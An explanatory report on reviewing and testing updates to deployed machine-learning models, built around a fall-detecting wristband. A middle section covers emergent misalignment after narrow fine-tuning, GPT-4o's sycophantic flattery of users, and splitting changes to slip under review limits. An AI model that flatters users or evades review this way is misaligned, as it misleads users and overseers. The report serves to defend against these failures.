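The wristband's model is too small and specialised for the rule to apply. The Commission treats 10²³ training operations as an indication that a model may be general-purpose. Training the fall detector from scratch on 600,000 events, with ten passes through the data and six operations per weight and event, takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, less than a billionth of that figure. If the company used 10²³ operations as its own cutoff for full review, every update would get light review. Under the one-third rule, a retraining from scratch would get full review, but a new alarm threshold for the whole fleet would not, because changing a threshold takes no training.

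### Vehicle software and approved properties

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates in road vehicles, sorts changes by their effects. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, an authority checks properties such as braking and steering before approving each type of vehicle for sale. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system. If the update would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one.

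A change to one number in the braking software can therefore need the authority's approval if it lengthens the stopping distance. A new version of the music player may be a thousand times larger and only need to be recorded, provided it doesn't affect safety. Another criterion in the regulation is whether an update adds or enables functions the vehicle didn't have when it was approved, so a harmless-looking file that switches on a disabled driving feature can need approval too.

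Manufacturers can give the software behind an approved system an identification number that changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. This works better than an ordinary version label because the number depends on how an update affects the approval. The manufacturer first assesses that effect. The authority audits the process for making these assessments and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, so it does not see every update that the manufacturer judged irrelevant to the approval.

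A wristband has no type approval, but the company can copy the method by listing what the last full review established. The list might include the share of falls detected, the number of false alarms per day, the delay before an alarm and the groups of wearers in the test data. Any change that could make an item on the list untrue then needs full review.

### A decision table for the wristbands

The company can combine these criteria by checking intended use first. A change that affects the purpose or who the wearers are gets full review, whatever its size. Otherwise, the company checks whether the change is on its list. An unlisted change gets full review, while a listed one gets light review if the list allows it and the change passes the tests named there. Engineers may ask for a stricter review than the list requires, but not a lighter one.

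The table below is invented, as are the limits for local updates. Its last column assumes that the company sells the wristband in the US as a medical device with an authorised plan.

| Change | Light review is enough if | Full review is necessary if | New FDA submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | One wristband adjusts it within an approved range and loses none of the recorded falls | The new value goes to the whole fleet or lies outside the range | No, if the plan lists the range and the test |
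| Last-layer update | One wristband makes it within all the limits for local updates | It goes to the whole fleet or exceeds a limit | No, if the plan lists automatic local updates |
| Adapter | Reviewers have already approved its size, position, limits and tests | It is the first of its kind | Probably, unless the plan lists it |
| New sensor input | A replacement motion sensor meets an approved specification and gives equivalent results | It adds another kind of signal, such as heart rate | No for a listed replacement, probably for a new signal |
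| Full retraining | Never | Always | No, if the plan lists it and the model passes the planned tests |

The alarm threshold shows why the number of devices matters. If a new threshold lowers the share of falls detected by one percentage point, and each wearer falls once a year, one wristband will miss one extra fall in a hundred years, while 10,000 wristbands will miss an extra 100 a year. The change is 4 bytes in both cases, but a fleet-wide threshold needs human review.

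The adapter has as many weights as the last layer, but it gets stricter review because neither the certified box nor the simple limit on score changes applies to the middle of the model. After reviewers have approved limits and tests for an adapter design, later updates to adapters of that design can get light review.

Sensor changes differ in a similar way. A replacement accelerometer should measure the same movement, so the company can record both sensors on one wrist and compare the scores. A heart rate sensor adds information that the old recordings of falls don't contain, so the company would have to record new falls before it could test the model. The FDA does allow a plan to include limited additions of new inputs, such as a patient's age, but the manufacturer has to specify them in advance.

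Full retraining always gets full review because it can alter every output and one faulty model would reach every wearer. This applies even when all the test scores stay the same, because a retrained model can behave differently on movements that the test events don't include. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, by Feng (2020), also warns that errors can add up when software approves one version after another on performance alone.

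Light review can also miss harmful local updates. If every wristband's update lowers detection by one percentage point, the fleet misses 100 more falls a year, as many as with a bad fleet-wide threshold. Yet an update with that fault has about a 37% chance of losing none of 100 randomly chosen falls. All the wristbands carry the same 100 recordings, with the same gaps, so 10,000 successful tests are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

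The company should give full review to the local update procedure and repeat that review whenever the training method, the limits or the recorded falls change. It can also take a random sample of local candidates each month, with the wearers' permission, and test them on a larger collection of falls. The last-layer weights of fifty candidates total only 400 KB. If several candidates fail on the same kind of fall, the company can suspend local updates across the fleet while people find the cause.

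## How small changes get past evaluation

A rule that assigns changes to light or full review can fail even when everyone follows it. A harmful change can get through in four ways:

- It alters few weights but has a large effect on behaviour.
- It counts as data or settings, so the checks for models don't apply to it.
- It goes through testing, but no test measures the property that changed.
- It arrives as several small changes, each below the limit for full review.

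### Few weights, large effect

The clearest experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then suggested violence as a quick way to make money, in response to a question that wasn't about code. About 20% of its answers were harmful.

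Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how the effect depends on the adapter's size, which depends on its rank. The wristband's adapter, with tables of 500 by 2 and 2 by 500, has rank 2, and doubling the rank would double the number of weights. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of four ranks for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, collected 800 answers and had another language model judge them.

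| Adapter rank | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter, at rank 1, produced harmful answers most often. The largest had 64 times as many weights but produced an eighth as many harmful answers, and training all 32 billion weights on the same data made only 0.3% of answers harmful. A company that based its level of review on the number of weights changed would have reviewed the rank-1 adapter least. A test for insecure code, the behaviour in the training data, would also have made that adapter look almost harmless.

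Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the habit of writing insecure code separately. Training instead strengthens the model's existing tendency towards harmful behaviour, because doing so makes insecure code slightly more likely. A larger adapter can learn the habit without strengthening that tendency.

But small adapters are not always worse. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate of harmful answers was about 2% or less at every rank. When the training data contained bad medical advice instead of code, training all the weights produced harmful answers about 22% of the time in the 32-billion-weight model and 24% in the smallest model. All these models belong to one family, and some results come from a single training run. The paper also gives rates between 3.4 and 5.1% for rank 32 alone, so small differences in the table mean little.

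Domingues and colleagues kept the rank at 32 and varied the model instead. They trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight models and 13 narrow datasets, and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' average scores had no clear relation to their size. They ranged from 0.001 for a model with 27 billion weights to 0.565 for one with 14 billion, and a model with 70 billion averaged 0.306. Adapters trained on the same questions with harmless answers had almost no effect.

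Some of this variation may have other causes. The model with the highest average also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The model with the lowest average has an unusual design in which the adapter reaches only some of the parts that combine information across a text.

The description of the training data is not a reliable guide either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and reproduced the effect. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and later risky advice no longer brought it back. But the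 safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

An update can also be a tiny file. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised a language model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Another table in the paper lists the starting score as 88%, which would make the gain much smaller, but the model's average over six maths tests also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%. The method spreads the 13 numbers across the model's layers through fixed random tables, so the update changes far more than 13 weights. A reviewer who looked only at the file would greatly underestimate how much of the model it alters.

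This result probably doesn't carry over directly to a wristband. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The wristband trains on examples with known answers, a method that needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Larger models also needed smaller updates, and the wristband's model is thousands of times smaller than theirs.

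Small updates can also seriously damage simpler models such as fall detectors, although these cannot develop emergent misalignment because they produce only a score and don't answer questions on unrelated subjects. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues studied image classifiers that keep adjusting only their normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network and hold less than 1% of its weights. With one method, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.9%. Attackers can also cause such damage by slipping malicious examples into the data for a local update.

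This failure shows up as a change in behaviour that the update was not meant to affect. Eight unrelated questions were enough to reveal it in the rank-1 adapter. If the wristband trains on false alarms from sweeping, its scores for sweeping should change, but its scores for falls from a chair should stay about the same. The company should therefore score every candidate update on a broad, fixed set of events before deciding on the type of review. If unrelated scores move by more than a preset amount, the update needs full review, whatever its size.

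### Changes that count as settings

A company can test its models carefully and still release a harmful settings file. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release routes that the security company had for its Falcon sensor, a program that detects attacks on customers' computers.

| | Sensor release | Rapid content |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Program code and machine-learning models | Patterns of suspicious behaviour, stored as configuration data |
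| Main check on each release | Automated and manual tests | An automatic validator |
| Rollout | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then all customers | No staged rollout |

The second route existed because attackers' methods change faster than a company can test and distribute new software. Customers could choose to stay one or two sensor versions behind, but that choice did not delay rapid content.

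In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version that added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the way Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the mismatch as an update that provided 21 fields to a sensor that expected 20.

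The mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months. The tests and the first four content releases had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released content with a specific pattern in that field. The validator passed the file because its checks were also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When a sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

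CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. The company had trusted the file because the validator had approved it, the template had passed a stress test in March and earlier releases had worked. But none of the earlier tests or releases had used field 21, so they provided no evidence about it.

This was a content update, not an update to a learned model. The sensor's machine-learning models went through staged release, so the case is evidence about release processes rather than how models fail.

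CrowdStrike's build software now checks that each template has the right number of inputs, and the sensor checks the length of the input list before reading from it. New tests put a specific pattern in every field instead of relying on wildcards, and each new piece of content gets its own test. CrowdStrike now sends a release to a small group first and then to larger ones, waiting at each stage to look for crashes and false alarms. Customers can also decide when and where to install rapid content.

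Staged release limits the number of computers that crash, but at least one has to crash before anyone notices the fault. Running the new file with the real sensor software would very probably have revealed it earlier, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor a relevant notification.

A similar mistake on the wristband could be harder to notice. Suppose its fall score runs from 0 to 1, but the developer's settings tool accepts thresholds from 0 to 100. Every earlier settings file used the default threshold, so the mismatch had no effect. Then an engineer enters 60. No score can reach 60, so all 10,000 wristbands stop raising alarms. They still show the time and count steps, so most wearers would not notice the fault until they fell.

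Two signs of this failure are outputs that change while the model version stays the same and a release record that lists only a format check for some type of file. The company can prevent it by putting every file that can alter the outputs through at least these two steps. An engineer first runs the file with the exact software the wristbands use and scores its results on the recorded falls, then releases it to a few wristbands before the rest. The scoring takes minutes at most, so it hardly delays an urgent fix.

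### Tests that measure something else

Full review can also miss a harmful change if nobody tests for it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version was sycophantic: it tended to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

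- Offline tests, which included maths, coding and general conversation, gave generally good results.
- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users, they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk and researchers there were studying related problems. The company trusted good measurements over a vague impression.

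The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o ran in OpenAI's data centres, so users did not have to install anything. A wristband that is switched off or out of range would keep a bad model for longer.

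OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. It published these plans within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

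Neither OpenAI's update nor CrowdStrike's involved a device that had learned from its own data, but controlled experiments show the same gap in testing. Domingues and colleagues found that adapters trained on insecure code had an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. In their own tests, they found more discrimination, with a shift of 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of adapters with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of behaviour.

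A standard benchmark can miss the problem too. Rao and colleagues used one that measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it did not test for the harmful answers their model gave to harmless questions.

An average can hide damage even if the test measures the right property. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three ways of adapting a small image classifier to distorted pictures, using 75 conditions (15 kinds of distortion at five levels). Each method raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 points but lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or blur, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The average gives every condition the same weight, so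 a camera used mostly in mild conditions might become less accurate overall even though the average rose.

In the same way, a wristband update could improve the average by greatly helping the few people who get 15 false alarms a day, while making the detector slightly worse for everyone else.

Two warning signs are an improvement that appears only in the measure used for training and a complaint from testers that no measurement explains. Before training, the company should list the ways a model could earn a good result wrongly and add a test for each, using data from another source. For example, a wristband could reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms of any kind, which the test on recorded falls should expose. Asking wearers whether they are satisfied would not help, because they would have no reason to complain about a silent wristband until someone fell. The company should also set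 a limit for each group of wearers and hold a release until somebody has investigated the testers' complaints.

### A large change in small parts

A series of small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose light review accepts any candidate whose fall detection rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, but together they would lower detection from 93% to 84%. This gradual loss through a series of approvals is called bio-creep, and one defence is to measure limits from the anchor rather than from the previous version.

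Many small updates can add up to a loss of accuracy. Press and colleagues tested image classifiers that receive no correct answers after release. After every 64 images, these classifiers adjust a few weights, usually to become more confident in their own predictions. Over 7.5 million images with slowly changing distortions, they updated about 117,000 times. Seven recently published methods, including some designed to prevent such a decline, ended up less accurate than a model that was never updated.

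One method, ETA, showed no sign of the problem on a test a tenth as long, where it reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the original model. On the medium-difficulty version of the long test, its accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the original. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such collapse, but their continuous test had only 256 updates, about 0.2% as many as the long test, and used different images. The two results are therefore compatible. Neither 256 successful updates nor a few months of successful local training would prove that a method is safe for years.

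As a simple remedy, Press and colleagues restored the original weights every 1,000 updates. This gave 38.9% on the medium test, better than any other method they tried. But each reset also discards useful learning, so Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model only when its predictions start to concentrate on a few classes. Measuring this concentration requires no correct answers, and its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88 in one of their tests. They reset the layers nearest the output first, because errors tend to appear there first, and reset more layers when the problem is worse.

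That sign would work less well for a fall detector, because almost all its outputs are "no fall" even when it works properly. A steady decline in its scores on the recorded falls would be a better sign. Errors should build up more slowly on the wristband than in these classifiers, because the wristband learns from the wearer's answers instead of its own predictions.

Small changes can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.50 and a recorded fall scores 0.65. In the same week, one team raises the threshold to 0.55, another releases a last-layer update that lowers this fall's score by 0.06, and a third changes a sensor filter, which lowers the score by another 0.06. Each change passes its own test, and so does any pair. With all three, the score is 0.53 and the threshold is 0.55, so the wristband misses the fall.

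OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. In its early assessment, the company said that the changes in its April update had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. It evaluated the combined model before release, but the evaluation did not include a test for sycophancy. Testing a combined model therefore helps only if the tests cover the behaviour that has changed.

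Limits on separate parts of the training data can fail in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made a language model more broadly harmful, instead of diluting the effect. The more harmful mixture would have passed a limit on the number of bad examples in each subject.

An engineer could also split a change on purpose. If deltas that change up to 1% of the weights get only light review, a retraining that changes 30% of them could be released as 30 deltas. This would be worse than one large release, because the wristbands would run 29 unfinished versions before the final one. Signs of splitting include several changes just below a limit, repeated changes to the same part of the model, and an update that makes sense only if another follows.

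To catch all these cases, the company should treat everything it has changed since the last full review as one change. Before each release, it should test the exact combination of weights, settings and software that the wristbands will run, and compare the results with the anchor's. If the total difference exceeds any limit, the next change needs full review, even if it is tiny. However, a series of harmless fixes can use up the permitted difference, so that an urgent fix has to wait for reviewers. The company can reduce that risk by scheduling a full review before the total reaches a limit.

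## Testing a candidate against the active model

Before promoting a candidate, the wristband company has to compare it with the active model. Automatic checks and human reviewers can use the same sequence of tests. The sequence starts with tests on stored data that need few resources and ends with real use by a few wearers, so most bad candidates fail before they can miss a wearer's fall.

| Step | What the company does | Reason to reject the candidate |
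|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrity checks | Checks the file and its base version, then runs it with the wristband's own software | Invalid scores, a wrong base version or slow responses |
| 2. Recent examples | Scores the newest labelled events, which training did not use | Lower accuracy than the active model |
| 3. Replay set | Scores stored events from earlier months | Worse results under earlier conditions |
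| 4. Subgroups | Repeats the comparison for groups such as wheelchair users | A loss in one group that the average hides |
| 5. Rare severe errors | Scores recorded falls, including unusual ones | A missed fall that the active model detects |
| 6. New errors | Lists all events that only the active model gets right | Several new errors of the same kind |
| 7. Shadow run | Scores live movements with both models but uses only the active model's alarms | Far more or far fewer alarms than expected |
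| 8. Staged release | Gives the candidate to a few wearers, then to more | A result that meets a stopping rule |

The integrity checks should cover the data as well as the file. If a faulty sensor reports the same value for days, a candidate that adapts to it will fail once the sensor works again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based system that looks for such faults before it relies on any accuracy figure. The system treats a channel as frozen only if its value stays constant for much longer than it ever did in clean data, because some channels are often idle, such as an accelerometer left on a bedside table every night.

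The recent examples should come from after the training period. Someone who sweeps for ten minutes may set off several nearly identical alarms. If the company splits the events randomly between training and testing, the candidate will train on near copies of its test events.

### New errors behind a better average

A negative flip is a case that the active model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. Suppose the active model detects 93 of 100 recorded falls. The candidate misses four of those but detects five of the seven that the active model missed, so its total rises to 94. If all four new misses are falls from a chair, the reviewer has found a serious fault that can't be seen in the total.

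Inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong are hard to predict. In image classifiers, they can include images the old model classified with high confidence, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of open language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions each solved 121 to 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those.

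Sheng and Lu tested whether warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the answer probabilities, could identify new errors without using the right answers. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Comparisons between the two versions helped more often with harder maths and code, but no signal was best for every task or every update. Developers therefore still need labelled examples to find new errors.

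One proposed fallback sends risky cases to the old model. A wristband could run both the old and new last layers and raise an alarm if either detects a fall. This would prevent the update from causing new missed falls, but it would keep every false alarm the update was meant to remove.

### How many events a comparison needs

Both models should score the same events, because only the events on which exactly one of them is right show which is better. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for such paired comparisons. For answers that are either right or wrong, it becomes:

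n = (a + b)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here n is the number of labelled events, d is the share on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the loss of accuracy that the test should detect. The value of a sets how often the test may indicate a loss that doesn't exist, and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value of b sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real loss of size δ, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

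Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of events, and the company wants to detect a one-point loss in accuracy. It then needs n = 6.18 × (0.04 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 2,500 labelled events. One wristband, with 60 labelled events a month, would take about 41 months to collect that many, while the whole fleet takes three hours.

| Loss to detect | Events on which one model is right | Events needed | Time for one wristband | Time for the fleet |
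|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 610 | 10 months | 45 minutes |
| 1 point | 2% | 1,230 | 21 months | 1.5 hours |
| 1 point | 4% | 2,470 | 41 months | 3 hours |
| 1 point | 10% | 6,180 | 8.6 years | 7.5 hours |
| 0.5 points | 4% | 9,890 | 13.7 years | 12 hours |

With 2,500 events, the models would disagree on about 100. If only the active model is right on 62 of these and only the candidate on 38, the test divides the difference between the counts, 24, by the square root of their sum, 10, to get 2.4. This exceeds the threshold of 1.645, so the company can conclude that the candidate is worse. One month of data from a single wristband would contain only two or three disagreements.

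Testing the models on separate groups of wearers takes far more data than testing both on the same events. If the models were 93% and 92% accurate, each group would have to supply about 8,600 events. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as the unpaired formula gave. In one example, three of five standard formulas and tools gave 515 cases instead of the required 1,028 when the user adjusted their output for pairing in the most obvious way.

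Small tests can easily miss real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a test on 500 cases has about a 25% chance of detecting the difference between two classifiers, while a test on 2,000 has nearly an 80% chance. To conclude that a candidate is worse by no more than one percentage point (the non-inferiority margin), the company must show that the plausible range for the loss in accuracy ends below one point. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on 4% of events, the company needs about 2,500 events for an 80% chance of showing this.

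The test also needs enough falls, because falls are too rare to affect overall accuracy much. To detect a one-point drop in the share of falls caught, with the same 4% disagreement between the models, the company needs about 2,500 falls. Even if every fall were labeled, the fleet would take three months to record that many, and one wristband would take about 2,500 years.

For small groups, it is better to test for large losses. If wheelchair users produce 2% of the events and the candidate is ten percentage points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. But if the two models disagree on 14% of wheelchair users' events, about 80 of those events are enough to detect the ten-point loss. Testing ten independent groups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false warning, so the company should use a stricter level for each group or treat a warning as a reason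 to collect more data.

The formula assumes that the events are independent, but 2,500 events from 40 people contain less information than 2,500 events from 2,500 people. Kotawala found a similar effect in a ranking of ten language models. When the questions were treated as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. Adjusting for questions in the same subject raised that number to six.

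### When a test finds no failures

A candidate that passes every test for severe errors can still make them. If its true failure rate is p, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the wristband's 100 recorded falls, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 recordings without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

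The bound is much weaker for rare kinds of fall. If only five of the 100 recordings show someone sliding out of a wheelchair, a candidate that detects all five could still miss 45% of such falls. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too high for so few trials.) The company should deliberately record more of the dangerous cases. Because these extra recordings are not a random sample of everyday falls, the company can use them as cases the candidate must pass, but not to estimate the overall miss rate.

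### Missing labels and labels from a model

The comparison is unfair because the wristband asks the wearer for a label only after the active model raises an alarm. If that alarm is false and the candidate would have avoided it, the wearer's "no" counts in the candidate's favor. But the wristband doesn't ask about false alarms that only the candidate would have raised, so those errors go unnoticed. The results can also leave out falls that only the candidate would have detected.

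The company can correct this during a shadow run by asking some wearers about movements that only the candidate scored as falls. A silent question on the screen is enough. Without such questions, a candidate that replaces 10 old false alarms with 15 new ones would look like an improvement.

Apple had a related problem with speech recognition. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) points out that transcripts edited by users would mostly contain errors the users had noticed, and that ratings would depend on users' goodwill and differ from person to person. Apple's phones therefore estimated the error rate from a separate model's confidence in each word.

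On 3,654 requests with human transcripts, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the actual rate was 12.0%. On users' phones, where nobody could check the answers, the estimate was 14.4% for 10,000 requests and about 13% for 100,000 or more. The researchers traced the remaining gap to recordings of background noise, which they had removed from the central test set. The method works for averages over very many requests, but its estimates are too noisy to judge a single phone.

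An estimate of this kind is misleading if the model that supplies the labels shares the candidate's faults. Paulik and colleagues based the confidence scores on features that were largely independent of the personalised vocabulary under test. If the wristband company used a larger model to label both the training and the test events, a candidate would be marked correct when it copied that model's mistakes. People should label at least some of the test events.

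### From a shadow run to staged release

A shadow run can catch faults that earlier tests miss, as it did in the robot-arm study by Qin and colleagues, but it can't show how people react to the new alarms. They may answer fewer questions or stop wearing the device.

Offline improvements can be a poor guide to live results. Paulik and colleagues tuned the personalisation of a news service twice. One run reduced the prediction error on stored data by 86% and the other by 23%, but daily article views in live experiments rose by almost the same amount, 1.98% and 1.87%. The offline figures are not directly comparable because the two runs defined a "read" article differently.

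The company should therefore release a shared candidate in stages. The plan below is invented and assumes that each stage lasts a week and each wearer falls once a year.

| Stage | Wristbands | Labelled events | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1,400 | 2 |
| Second | 1,000 | 14,000 | 19 |
| Third | 10,000 | 140,000 | 192 |

The second stage can reveal a fairly small rise in false alarms. If none of its 1,000 wristbands crashes, the crash rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 30 crashes across the fleet. But 19 falls are far too few to measure a small loss in detection, so the evidence on falls has to come mainly from recordings made before the release.

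A release should stop immediately after certain results, such as a crash or a confirmed fall that the new model missed and the old one would have detected. To find these falls, the wristband has to keep running the old last layer in the background.

A company that checks every day will eventually see a bad result by chance, so it needs a statistical rule to limit false alarms. With five equally spaced looks at the data, an ordinary two-sided 5% test wrongly reports a difference about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) evaluates models with group sequential testing, which divides the permitted 5% among the planned looks. It uses Pocock's method, under which each of the five looks would require a result at about the 1.6% level. Allowing a decision at any moment requires still stronger evidence, and roughly doubled the threshold in Kotawala's analysis.

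A stopping rule also has to cover unclear results. *The Challenger* (2025) treats the decision as a choice between switching to the candidate, discarding it and continuing the test. Waiting reduces the risk of a mistake, but if the candidate is better, waiting also keeps wearers on the worse model for longer. The company should set a date when it will end the test and return to the active model if the result is still unclear.

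Sadeghian and colleagues use a similar default in their system. It first sends 20% of new cases to the candidate, then all of them, while the old model continues to score cases for comparison. The system switches back to the old model if the candidate's accuracy falls below the old model's by more than a set margin, or if the labels don't arrive in time. At the end, the candidate must also be the correct model in a large enough share of the cases where only one model is right. With 100 such cases, 55 are enough. This threshold is fairly low, since a candidate with no real advantage would reach it roughly one time in six.

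While labels are missing, the system rejects a candidate if it gives the same answer to every input, the active model's answers still vary, and the two models often disagree. Disagreement alone is not a reason to reject, because after a real change in the data, a good candidate may disagree with an outdated model almost all the time. A fall detector would need a different version of this check, because both models report "no fall" for almost every movement and so rarely disagree. The company could instead compare how many alarms each model raises.

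Sadeghian and colleagues tested the whole system on eight real data streams and five that they had altered, and found that staged release often did not help. When the penalty for retraining equalled the penalty for a single wrong prediction, removing staged release and its rollbacks improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On a stream with corrupted data, which they had chosen to show the value of rollback, the full system did worse than policies that simply retrained.

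Delay is one likely reason, because at the default settings the two stages add 3,700 cases to an adaptation cycle that would otherwise take about 2,700. The experiments counted every error as equally harmful, but a missed fall can be far worse than a false alarm. They are good evidence that staged release has a downside, but only weak evidence about whether a medical device should do without it.

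### Testing a procedure that produces 10,000 models

When each wristband trains its own last layer, the fleet no longer has a common candidate. Pooling 60 events from each of 10,000 wristbands tests the update procedure, but each candidate is still tested on only its own 60 events. An average accuracy gain of one point could mean that every wristband gained one point, or that 9,000 gained two points while 1,000 lost eight.

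Google published an early method for studying such differences. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, used it for a keyboard model that predicts the next word. Each phone took these steps:

1. It kept the oldest 80% of its stored text for training and the newest 20% for testing.
2. It measured the shared model's accuracy on the test text.
3. It trained a personal copy of the model.
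4. It measured the copy's accuracy on the same test text.
5. It sent Google the change in the measurements and kept the text.

The phones did not use the personal models for actual predictions. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two points. With the worst settings, personalisation lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. In another comparison, one setting raised average accuracy by 1.8 points and another by 1.5, but the second gave more users a gain of at least two points (39% instead of 29%) and also produced more large losses. A developer who saw only the averages would have missed this trade-off.

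Wang and colleagues also proposed a gate that accepts or rejects each personal model based on that model's own results. This suits a keyboard because people type a lot, but a wristband that holds back 20% of its 60 events has only 12 for the test. If the candidate and active models disagree on 4% of events, 61% of wristbands will have no disagreements in their test data, so the decision will depend entirely on how the gate treats a tie.

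A gate that rejects a candidate only if it makes more new errors than it corrects would reject about 23% of candidates that are one point worse than the active model, but also about 18% of those that are equally good. Paulik and colleagues likewise found at Apple that results from one device were too uncertain, and only results pooled across many devices were informative.

Testing on each wristband is still useful for finding serious faults. A candidate that misses 10% of falls has almost no chance of detecting every fall in 100 randomly chosen fall recordings, and an alarm count soon shows whether a detector has stopped raising alarms. Reviewers have to look for smaller losses in the pooled results, which they can use to approve, change or stop the procedure. Approving it means accepting that some wearers will get a slightly worse model and that nobody can identify which models are worse.

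Reviewers can use the spread of the results to judge how common that is. With 4% disagreement and 60 test events, the measured difference between two equally accurate models has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a five-point loss on one wristband may be chance. If the standard deviation across the fleet is much larger than 2.6 points, the updates are probably helping some people and harming others, and reviewers should look for what the people harmed have in common.

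The pooled results can also leave people out. Apple's phones took part only if their owners had opted in, and only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network. A similar rule for wristbands could exclude people who often forget to charge them, and those people may also be the most likely to fall.

### Different checks for fine-tuning and retraining

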